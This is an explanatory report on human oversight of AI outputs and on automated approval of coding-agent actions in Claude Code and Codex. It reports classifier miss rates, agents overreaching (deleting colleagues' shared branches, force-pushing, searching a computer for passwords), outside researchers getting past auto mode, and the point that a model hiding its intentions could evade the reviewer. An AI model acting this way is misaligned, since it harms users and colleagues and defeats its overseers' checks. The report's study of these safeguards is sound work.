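People worked more slowly with any of the displays than they did unaided. Search results alone took the most time, perhaps because raters had to search them for the relevant passage. A bank that adds evidence to its screen should therefore expect a new employee to make better decisions, but probably fewer per hour.

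Jain and colleagues also offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% right. Unaided raters who were offered the bonus did better on the sentences that the AI got wrong (67.1%, compared with 61.4% without the offer), but their overall accuracy hardly changed. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still followed its mistakes. With the bonus, the advantage of seeing evidence also shrank to 3.5 points, a difference that could have been chance. More careful raters may need the AI's help less, and paying people to be careful doesn't seem to protect them from a persuasive wrong answer.

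### What changed with practice

In a third wave of experiments, Jain and colleagues used the same pool of raters, who had by then done more fact-checking. Individual raters working unaided judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 doubtful sentences, they were correct 74.1% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the unaided group in the second wave.

Showing these raters evidence no longer made a significant difference. The full display, with evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. They were right about 70.0% of the doubtful sentences, four percentage points below unaided raters. When the researchers again combined a majority vote on the 280 with the AI's verdicts on the rest, total accuracy was 90.3% with unaided raters, 90.5% with raters shown evidence and 88.9% with raters shown the full display.

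Practice probably accounts for a good part of the earlier rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, because in these totals practised people working unaided made about half that gain, with fewer votes per sentence. The benefit of dividing the sentences between people and the AI held up better than the benefit of any display.

A new employee at the bank might not know where to find the rule on transaction charges, so a quotation would help. A year later, the same employee may be able to find the rule in the fee sheet without the reviewer's help. If the screen also shows a verdict, it could now be making the employee's decisions worse. The bank would need to repeat its comparison as employees gain experience and whenever it changes the reviewer. The AI in these experiments was a 2024 model, and people would probably outperform a newer one on fewer sentences.

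### Whether people read the evidence

Evidence can only help people who look at it. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) report in *Show me the evidence* that in earlier studies of AI answers with links to outside web pages, people clicked the links only 10% to 28% of the time. They tested whether people would read more if the evidence were one click away on the same screen.

The study's 208 participants each assessed an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking datasets. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. Everyone could open two evidence documents and had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

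About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants said they used the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. They accepted the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. The type of explanation did not significantly affect how often they accepted the verdict.

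This looks more encouraging about explanations than the results from Google DeepMind, but the two experiments tested different things. Warren and colleagues gave every group both the evidence and the verdict, so their experiment can't show how much either contributed. They also chose the claims so that the AI was wrong about half of them, which may have made participants more suspicious than they would be of a good reviewer. Participants could also avoid deciding a doubtful case by choosing "do more research", an option that an employee who must send or block a reply before the end of the day doesn't have for long. Even with the documents in front of them, participants accepted more than a third of the wrong verdicts.

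Participants did read less when they were given an explanation. In the group without one, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. If the bank puts an explanation above the fee sheet, some employees will read it instead of the sheet. Participants who trusted the AI more also relied less on the evidence, even though they most needed it to check the AI.

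The researchers had removed the names of the evidence's sources to avoid bias. Participants complained and tried to guess which documents were reliable, often treating statistics as a sign of quality. The bank should therefore show each quotation's source and date. Otherwise, a percentage from last year's fee sheet could convince the person deciding because it is precise, even if it is out of date.

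The wording of the question may matter too. In their first few trial sessions, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true, and people concentrated on the evidence and largely ignored the AI. They wanted to study reactions to the AI, so they changed the question to whether to use its verdict. The bank wants its employee to concentrate on the evidence, so it could ask "Is this reply right?" rather than "Do you agree with the reviewer?", although a few trial sessions are very slight support for this.

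*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) tested more directly what happens when a system offers evidence but no recommendation. The 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in each set of 16 words. Some saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Others saw no recommendation but could explore evidence and uncertainty.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people exploring evidence took 48.5 seconds per decision on average, compared with 28.9 for people with only a recommendation. If the same times applied at the bank, exploring evidence would increase the time needed for 200 doubtful replies from 1.6 hours to 2.7.

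Recommendations led people to accept a theme on less evidence than unaided people required, and participants who knew more about the task were just as susceptible. People who had help but no recommendation kept about the same standard as the unaided group. Benk and Miller argue that this matters for oversight because it changes which mistakes people make, even if the total stays the same. At the bank, an employee who agrees more readily that something is wrong will block more good replies.

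### Deciding before seeing the verdict

Withholding the verdict altogether deprives people of it even when it is right. A compromise is to make them think before they see it. Psychologists call such designs cognitive forcing functions, and medicine used them, as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis, before they were applied to AI.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran an influential early test with 199 online participants. People looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and picked a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think:

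- they chose first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer;
- they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear;
- they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion right away chose the right one only 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people using the three forcing designs. These designs also reduced the share who followed the wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%. But people with no AI were right 49% of the time on the same meals.

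Across all the meals, people were about as accurate with the forcing designs (57%) as without them (56%). Both figures were well above the 42% for people working alone. If people caught more of the AI's mistakes but did no better overall, they must have gained less from its correct suggestions. The averages imply that accuracy on meals where the AI was correct fell from about 72% to about 67% with the forcing designs. The designs therefore reduced over-reliance but also increased under-reliance. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on which mistakes do more harm.

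The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so a plain 30-second wait did about as well as asking for a first answer. But that wait would add an hour and 40 minutes over 200 replies.

People also found the forcing designs more complex. Across the experiment, those who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. If the bank lets its employees vote for their favourite screen, they may choose the one that misleads them most. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking improved from 2% to 11% with these designs on the full task of choosing both ingredients, while people who enjoy it less improved from 3% to 6%, which could have been chance.

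Asking people for a first answer creates another difficulty, because they tend to stick to it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 judgments from ten datasets on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and misleading headlines. People adopted correct AI advice only 34% of the time when it contradicted their own judgment. They were better at resisting bad advice, rejecting 80% of it.

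Berger and colleagues propose never showing people the AI's advice. A person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the advice. The researchers tested this method by recombining judgments that people had already made. In all ten datasets, it was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by an average of about 4.5 percentage points.

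The method needs a second person whenever the first disagrees with the AI, which happened in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. For 200 replies, that means another 44 to 98 checks. Less accurate people gained 17 points over ordinary AI advice when the second person was one of the best performers, but did about a point worse when the second person was one of the weakest. A bank with one very good reviewer should therefore probably use that person to settle disagreements rather than to read every reply.

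The method also depends on the AI usually being right. It beat ordinary advice by 10.4 points when the AI was right and lost to it by 11.9 points when the AI was wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time across the datasets, so the method's gains outweighed its losses overall. If both effects held in other cases, the method would break even with an AI that is right about 53% of the time. For the doubtful sentences at Google DeepMind, where the AI was right 60.5% of the time, the expected gain would be only about 1.6 points. Separate judgments therefore seem better suited to a general mix of cases than to the difficult ones left for people after the reviewer has decided those it is confident about.

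Medical experiments have had mixed results on whether people should see the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. In the randomised trial *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians scored 75% on diagnostic cases with conventional resources alone. They scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave its opinion after theirs, a difference that was not significant. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that clinicians with the AI did not reliably beat the AI alone in this trial.

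Making a decision before consulting an AI doesn't guarantee independence from it. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors who made a diagnosis before consulting an AI ended up agreeing with it more than doctors who used it throughout. This is weak evidence, because only 11 doctors took part and the two groups had different levels of experience.

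The reviewer could also make people answer a question about the AI's work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tried this with 214 people who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained deliberate errors. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, a second had to say what would happen if a key step failed or changed, a third did both, and a fourth only clicked to proceed.

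People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who answered the what-if question. However, neither group differed significantly from the people who just clicked, so the experiment doesn't show that either question is better than none. The questions did not significantly increase mental effort. Participants found the what-if question more helpful even though it had the highest rate of over-reliance, which is another reason not to judge a screen by how much people like it.

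### A default screen

For replies that the reviewer can't settle, these results favour showing the employee the evidence before the reviewer's verdict. The employee would see the customer's question, the draft reply and the relevant lines of the fee sheet, with the sheet's date and a link to the whole document. The employee would answer whether the reply is right, and only then see the reviewer's verdict and reasoning. If the employee and the reviewer disagreed about a costly reply, a second employee would decide without seeing either answer.

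The quotation has to be long enough to show what the figure means. On its own, "23.99%" will seem to confirm the draft, but if the screen shows the whole line, the employee can see that it concerns late payments and spot the mistake without any reasoning from the reviewer.

A confidence score is more useful for choosing which replies to send to the employee than as something the employee sees. The employee's list is already limited to doubtful replies, and the experiments give little reason to think that seeing the score will help the employee tell the reviewer's good verdicts from its bad ones.

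One exception is evidence that a person can reproduce. If a reviewer runs a piece of code and it crashes, the crash report belongs on the first screen even though it strongly implies a verdict. The case for holding back the reviewer's conclusions is strongest when a person would have to take them on trust.

The bank should also be willing to show employees no evidence, since practised raters gained no accuracy from it and reading it takes time. To find out whether its own employees still benefit, the bank could give some of them the evidence and others only the draft, then compare their accuracy and speed.

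### Experts, long documents and urgent decisions

Most of these experiments used members of the public on short tasks, but evidence from medicine suggests that many experts fail to spot wrong verdicts. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

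When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy among inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among the very experienced it fell much less, from 82.3% to 45.5%, but they still got more than half of the affected mammograms wrong. The suggestions were simulated and the error rate was high, so the figures don't predict what would happen in a hospital. They do suggest that withholding the verdict matters at least as much for an expert as for a beginner, since the expert has more correct judgment to lose. Evidence may matter less to an expert, as it did to practised fact-checkers.

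*AI Consilium* reports that in another randomised study, by Jabbour and colleagues, biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

An employee can check a few quoted sentences about a fee or a fact. But when the output summarizes a long document, such as a 60-page contract, the reviewer has to choose which passages to quote, and an employee who sees only those can't tell what the reviewer left out. The employee would need to sample other parts of the contract, which would use up much of the time the quotations save.

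Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, studied how the timing of AI help affects people working from several documents. They asked 393 participants to decide a civic question and justify their decision in an essay, using documents that varied in relevance and reliability. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes, with access to an AI chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

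With 30 minutes, people who began on their own wrote better essays and remembered more of the documents than people who had the chatbot from the start. This fits the case for letting people form a view first. But with 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start did better.

The bank can't base its time limits on this experiment, which tested a chatbot that helps to write an essay rather than a reviewer that returns a verdict. But the reversal makes sense, because a person who can't read all the material in time has no sound first judgment to protect.

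For urgent decisions, it may be best to show the reviewer's main finding at once, next to the one piece of evidence that would confirm or refute it. If a payment is about to leave an account, making someone wait 30 seconds or write down a first answer could do more harm than good. But if the bank can hold the payment or reply for a few minutes without much harm, it can give the employee time to look at the evidence first.

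## Automated approval of an AI agent's actions

A coding agent is an AI system that writes code and runs commands on a developer's computer, so its mistakes can delete files or publish private data. The usual safeguard was for the agent to ask the developer before each risky step, but these requests arrive while the developer is busy with something else, which leaves less time to consider them. Now a second model often approves or blocks the step instead, without anyone reading the request.

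Anthropic launched auto mode for its coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in March 2026. OpenAI released Auto-review for its agent, Codex, in April. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, as Hall reported in *PSA* (2026). According to Anthropic's current documentation, recent versions start in auto mode on every plan, though organisations that have configured the software for health data still start with manual approval. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other apps, which can send messages and handle files as well as write code.

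### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the old default, under which the agent asked for approval before writing any file or running any shell command (a text instruction to the computer). Developers couldn't start a long task and walk away, because the agent would soon stop and wait for them.

Users approved 93% of these requests in March and 97% by August. Anthropic takes this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people who get too many requests stop reading them.

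OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of requests. Like a clerk's override rate, this rate alone is weak evidence of how well the reviewer judges them, because most requests are probably for harmless, routine commands that deserve approval.

Users often avoid permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

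Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found the same problem among OpenAI's own staff. A sizable minority had given blanket approval to commands beginning with "python", which lets an agent run any Python program. Many developers had therefore given up much of their review before a second model took it over.

### How auto mode decides

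Suppose a developer at the bank tells Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same code, and colleagues may still need the branches on the shared server. The agent lists those branches, picks the ones whose names match a pattern and prepares a command to delete them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts this example from the company's log of incidents.

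In auto mode, an action goes through up to three steps before it runs:

1. Fixed rules approve actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files. Rules the user has written also apply, but auto mode suspends the very broad ones, because they would hide the most dangerous commands from the reviewer.
2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead without review. The developer can inspect them later with version control, software that keeps a history of changes to the code.
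3. Everything else goes to the automated reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

The current documentation lists some exceptions. Edits to certain protected files go to the reviewer, and the agent asks the user before it first reads something outside the project. If the reviewer returns no verdict, the action doesn't run.

The deletion is a shell command, so it reaches the reviewer. Anthropic calls this reviewer a classifier, though it is a language model that follows written instructions. It reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. In the March design, it doesn't see what the agent writes about those actions, or the files, web pages and command results the agent has read.

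Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier because they might persuade it. For example, an agent could claim that the user had implicitly approved the deletion earlier. Anthropic also withholds the files and web pages because they can contain instructions that an attacker has planted. A separate context can help any reviewer judge independently, and withholding this material makes the separation stricter.

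Withholding so much from the classifier makes some actions hard to assess. If the agent cancels a job called "abc123" that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the name up or made it up. In Anthropic's tests of the alternatives, however, the classifier was worse at catching overreaching actions when it was given everything. When it was given only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

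The classifier has to decide both what the command does and what the user agreed to. Under its instructions, anything the agent chose for itself is unauthorised. A user who asks the agent to "clean up old branches" hasn't specified which branches or agreed to delete the ones on the shared server, so the classifier should block the agent from deleting them. A question such as "can we fix this?" doesn't count as an instruction to fix it.

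The user can clear many blocks by giving approval in the conversation. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user must name both the action and what makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" isn't enough to allow a force push, which overwrites a branch's history, because it doesn't specify the branch. Each approval normally covers only one action.

A prohibition such as "don't push" stays in force until the user lifts it, but the classifier has to find it in the conversation each time it reviews an action. The software shortens long conversations to save space, and if this removes the message, the classifier can no longer enforce the prohibition. The documentation therefore recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

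Consent is harder to trace when one agent gives work to another, because the task looks to the second agent like an instruction from a user. The classifier therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while the task can still be compared with what the user asked for. It also checks the second agent's work at the end, but this check only adds a warning to the report.

### How Auto-review decides

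OpenAI's Codex agent runs in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can reach the internet. Codex can act within these limits without asking for approval, but it must make a request to do anything outside them. These requests previously went to the user. With Auto-review on, they go to a second Codex agent, whose only job is to approve or deny them.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* stresses that automated review changes who answers the approval request but does not change the sandbox. The reviewer considers what the user asked for, the company's security policy and the damage the action could do. It can approve a risky action if the user explicitly requested that action. It occasionally looks up missing information before deciding, which makes it a simple reviewing agent.

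The two companies give their reviewers different things to read:

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Skips review | Reading, searching and most edits inside the project | Anything the sandbox allows |
| Reviewer reads | The user's messages and the agent's actions | The user's messages, the agent's visible messages, its actions and their results |
| Withheld | The agent's messages and the results of its actions | The agent's hidden reasoning |

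OpenAI's reviewer could see where the name "abc123" came from, but it can also read a misleading explanation from the agent or a planted instruction in a file. Anthropic's tests suggest that its own classifier performs better without this material, but a reviewer built differently might make better use of it.

When either system blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. In the branch example, the agent might delete only local copies or ask the developer which branches to remove. If the blocks continue, auto mode goes back to asking the user, and Auto-review interrupts the agent.

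This puts both systems close to the fifth degree of authority, since the reviewer decides almost every case it receives. GitHub gives its model less authority. Thomas's *GitHub Copilot généralise les autorisations assistées dans ses outils de développement* describes an assisted mode, generally available since 26 October, in which a model approves only clearly safe actions and a person decides on the rest.

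### Fewer false blocks, more misses

Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the second stage reads the same material, reasons about it and makes the final decision.

Anthropic tested the March version on three sets of actions:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
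|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked, in 10,000 actions from real use | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data outside missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage flags. It can release those actions but can't catch any that the first stage missed, so adding it can only raise the miss rate. However, it also reduces false blocks. For every 10,000 harmless actions, the first stage alone would wrongly block about 850, and the two stages together would wrongly block about 40.

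The 17% miss rate reflects about nine misses among 52 overreaching actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. An employee had refused each of these actions or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes overreaching actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier may also be more likely to miss.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, it took a user's request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission for a force push. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good. Developers have an advantage here because they know what they meant by their instructions.

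These rates are close to those of the bank's reviewer, so if dangerous actions are as rare as the bank's bad replies, most blocks will be wrong. Wrongly blocking an agent usually does little harm, though. Unlike the bank's customer, who gets no answer, the agent gets a reason for the block and tries something else, often without the developer noticing.

A miss can do much more harm, as when the agent deletes a colleague's work. Anthropic accepted more misses because it built auto mode partly for people who had switched off every check, and a reviewer that misses 17% of the actions it should block is a large improvement for them. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every request.

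### Ten thousand actions at OpenAI

Trębacz and colleagues use a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI to illustrate how Auto-review changes a developer's workload. Of the 10,000, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of these and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

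The developers therefore got 3 requests instead of 720, few enough that they might well read each one carefully. Hardly anyone would give full attention to all 720. The proportions depend on the sandbox and the kind of work, and a badly configured sandbox would send the reviewer many more routine requests.

The snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. OpenAI measured misses separately, on synthetic cases in which an agent went further than its user wanted. The reviewer denied 90.3% of these. If it caught the same share in real use and all seven denials were right, it would have let through slightly less than one overreaching action, or more if the real cases were harder.

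OpenAI's reported 99.1% approval rate has a similar limitation. The researchers calculated it on requests that users had approved, so it mainly shows that the reviewer rarely blocks requests that users allow. If some of those users approved requests without reading them, the reviewer could score well by repeating their mistakes.

Internally, OpenAI combines the automated reviewer with other controls. OpenAI (2026) describes a fixed list of websites that Codex may reach, rules for particular commands and detailed logs of Codex's actions. When a security alert goes off, another AI system reads those logs and gives its analysis to the security team. OpenAI therefore lets automated review replace the developer's approval of individual actions, but uses it to inform the people who investigate incidents.

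### The experiment with 1,053 testers

The strongest evidence for replacing the developer's approval comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work with Claude Code. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it.

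The testers refused the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. The classifier, given the same commands, blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two objected, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the software had stopped every command that either the person or the classifier objected to, it would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%. That is 800 more than the person would have stopped alone, but only six more than the classifier would have stopped alone. Stopping those six would have required people to answer every request in 1,053 sessions.

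The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% overall. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. These commands seem to have been harder for people to catch too, or at least to have looked more like ordinary work.

These figures can also be used to calculate the recall below which adding the classifier makes matters worse. With people catching 13.6% on their own and 5% of what the classifier passes, that break-even recall is about 9%. If people stopped checking altogether once the classifier was there, the break-even would rise only to 13.6%, far below the classifier's actual recall of 89%. Automation bias is therefore a weak reason to reject the classifier when people check as little as these testers did, because it can't reduce their checking by much.

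How far this applies to real work depends on why the testers missed so many dangerous commands. Approval fatigue is part of the reason. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. But fatigue doesn't explain why the early rate was also very low, since the testers had not yet had time to tire.

The setting probably explains much of the rest. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so none of their own files or their colleagues' work was at risk. A developer might refuse a command to delete a database at work but approve it in an exercise, reasonably assuming that the database doesn't matter. Anthropic hid the purpose of the test, which kept testers from looking out for dangerous commands but couldn't reproduce the risks of real work.

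The experiment also compares the classifier with people answering a stream of requests, which is how developers normally use the software. It doesn't show how well a person could do by stopping to examine a single important command. If such a person caught half of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, blocking every command that either the person or the classifier objected to would prevent 995 of the 1,053, or 94.5%. Such a gain would be substantial and might justify asking a person when the stakes are high.

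The planted commands measure only recall, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The March figure of 0.4% suggests that auto mode is far from blocking everything, though Anthropic has changed the system since. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one block. It is unclear whether those blocks prevented harm or delayed legitimate work, because the share that were correct is unknown.

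### Single requests and whole plans

People are much more willing to reject an agent's whole plan than a single action. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent studies the task and proposes what to do before it edits anything. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of requests for individual actions.

Part of the difference must come from what people are judging. A user can reject a safe plan because it takes the wrong approach, and ask for a revised one, so some of the 39% are ordinary editing with no danger involved. Users have less reason to object to a single command within a task they have already agreed to.

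Still, it is hard to reject two plans in five by reflex. People seem to read plans and form a view of them, as they were supposed to do with requests to approve single actions. A plan also lets developers judge whether the agent will do what they want, which they understand better than the classifier does. In the branch example, a developer who saw a plan listing 30 branches on the shared server would have a good chance of noticing that colleagues still needed some of them.

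The software already lets users combine human and automated review. When a plan is ready, the user can approve it and have auto mode check the individual steps, approve it and check each edit personally, or send it back. With the first option, a person decides what the agent should do, and the automated reviewer checks for steps that go beyond that.

Approving an agent's plan can't replace checking the steps it takes. The agent may discover halfway through that it lacks a password and search the computer for one, even though the plan didn't include that search. Anthropic's incident log includes a case like this. A long plan could also become another thing people approve without reading, especially if the agent produced one every few minutes.

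GitHub's assisted mode reduces the number of requests in another way. If its model approved the same 713 requests as OpenAI's reviewer, the developer would read the remaining seven instead of all 720. The agent would have to wait for the developer to answer each one, so the mode suits a developer at their desk better than one who has left the agent running overnight.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real use in May and June 2026. It had a model regrade sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. The model scored the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant serious damage, such as deleting rows from a database that customers depend on.

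Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm at that level that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested. Unlike in the experiment, people were doing real work, so they had something to lose.

But each figure is a share of flagged sessions, so it depends on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose they flag 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions. Then 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions is 63 harmful sessions, and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions is 72. Auto mode would look safer despite having slightly more harmful sessions. Comparing harmful sessions as a share of all sessions would avoid this problem.

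The two groups of users may differ as well. Auto mode wasn't yet the default, so people had to choose it, and those who did may have been more experienced or have worked on safer projects. People also tend to use auto mode for longer tasks, which give an agent more opportunities to do damage, so the bias could run the other way. A fairer test would randomly assign similar users to manual approval or auto mode.

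Anthropic found that auto mode users at business customers produce about 25% more pull requests, but this may be because productive developers are quicker to adopt auto mode.

### Outside tests and critics

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies judging their own products. One independent evaluation is much less favourable. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April on 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the instruction didn't specify how much the agent could touch or how much risk it could take. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far.

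One reason was that 36.8% of the actions never reached the classifier, because they were edits to files inside the project. In cleanup tasks, for example, the agent's usual command was sometimes unavailable, so the agent instead edited a file that recorded the system's state, which could have the same effect. Auto mode missed 92.9% of the overreaching actions in those tasks.

Of the 160 actions the classifier did see, it missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks and most real requests are probably clearer. Together, the two results suggest that the classifier is far better at recognising a dangerous command than at working out what a vague instruction allows. The planted commands in Anthropic's experiment were clearly dangerous,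 so its 89% is weak evidence of how the classifier handles vague instructions.

Anthropic has changed the classifier since April, and now gives it more information about the project before some destructive commands. Most edits inside the project still skip review, so improving the classifier's judgment wouldn't affect them. A bank that kept important settings in its project files would need a fixed rule to protect them, or a person to inspect the changes afterwards.

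Adversarial tests have produced mixed results. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned found no successful attacks on three of its models in auto mode, but an outside researcher later made a few attempts to get past the system and succeeded in most of them.

Some users welcome auto mode without considering it safe. In *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7*, thezvi calls it much safer than running with no checks, and notes that many people had been approving requests mostly without thinking. The developer Simon Willison was more critical when auto mode came out. He wrote in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) that he preferred a sandbox that restricts files and internet access with fixed rules, because an AI reviewer may not give the same answer every time.

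In August, Willison (2026) accepted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode was better than constantly asking people for approval. But he pointed out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's results. He prefers sandboxes, which are compatible with either kind of approval because they limit the damage from a wrong verdict whether a person or a model gave it. OpenAI's design already depends on a sandbox.

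### What the companies still leave to people

Both companies say their reviewer doesn't guarantee safety. Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review isn't meant to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions. They recommend other kinds of monitoring for that risk.

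Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers rely on. It gives similar advice for its other apps. *Get started with Claude Cowork* tells users to watch closely, or consider switching to manual approval, when the work involves money, important files or messages sent in their name.

The advice matters more outside programming, where mistakes are often harder to undo. A developer can usually restore a file from version control, but nobody can take back an email that a customer has read. Anthropic says it used its findings from Claude Code to strengthen auto mode in all its products. But the figures it published in August cover only Claude Code, and they don't show how well the check recognises a message the user wouldn't have sent.

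Some of these products keep a person involved in particular kinds of action. Cowork, Anthropic's app for office tasks, asks before permanently deleting files. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* requires the user's permission before the agent enters sensitive information into a website, and prohibits purchases. Inc. Russia reports that Claude Duet, an assistant Anthropic introduced in October, uses the same classifier as Claude Code but shows the user every payment, outgoing message, signature and deletion before it goes ahead. These rules depend on what the action does, so they still apply when the classifier is wrong with high confidence.

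Anthropic advises people to review important actions personally, but human testers in one experiment caught just 13.6% of dangerous commands. The advice makes sense only if people review those few actions much more carefully than the testers did. Someone who switches to manual approval for an important job but clicks through the requests as usual would probably be less safe than in auto mode.

A user can also stay in auto mode but require their own approval for certain actions, such as sending email or pushing code to a server. The person's answer then replaces the automated check for that action, so the classifier can't catch what the person approves out of habit.

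## Overrides, escalation and checks on the reviewer

Any automated reviewer will sometimes be wrong, so an organisation has to decide who can correct it and how they will find out about its mistakes. An override sets aside the reviewer's verdict in a particular case. It can stop an output the reviewer passed or allow one it blocked, and an organisation can give these two powers to different people.

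### Who can set a verdict aside

It is usually safe to let many people stop an AI's outputs or actions. If an employee at the bank wrongly holds back a good reply, a customer waits longer for an answer, but wrongly releasing a blocked reply may lead the customer to act on a wrong fee. The difference is greater for an AI agent, because a wrongly stopped deletion can go ahead an hour later, while a wrongly allowed one may be permanent. A system may therefore let anyone stop an action but let only a few people, or nobody, release a blocked one. The opposite arrangement makes sense when a wrong block does more harm, such as by delaying a repair to a service that is already down.

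The user knows what they meant by an instruction, so they are well placed to release an action that the reviewer wrongly took to be unauthorised. They are less well placed when the action would harm someone else. For example, a developer who approves deleting 30 shared branches may be approving the loss of colleagues' work. The organisation that deploys the system can protect those colleagues with a fixed rule, but it writes the rule before seeing the case.

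The person affected by the outcome usually can't override the reviewer or escalate its verdict. The law lets a credit card applicant contest some automated decisions, but only after they are made, and someone at the bank still decides whether to change them. If the reviewer blocks an answer to a customer, the customer may not know there was a verdict to contest.

### Claude Code after a block

Anthropic divides the blocking rules for Claude Code's classifier into two kinds. Hard rules, such as the built-in one against sending private data outside, apply whatever the user says. Soft rules, such as the one against force pushes, do not apply if the user specifically asks for the action or if the settings contain an exception.

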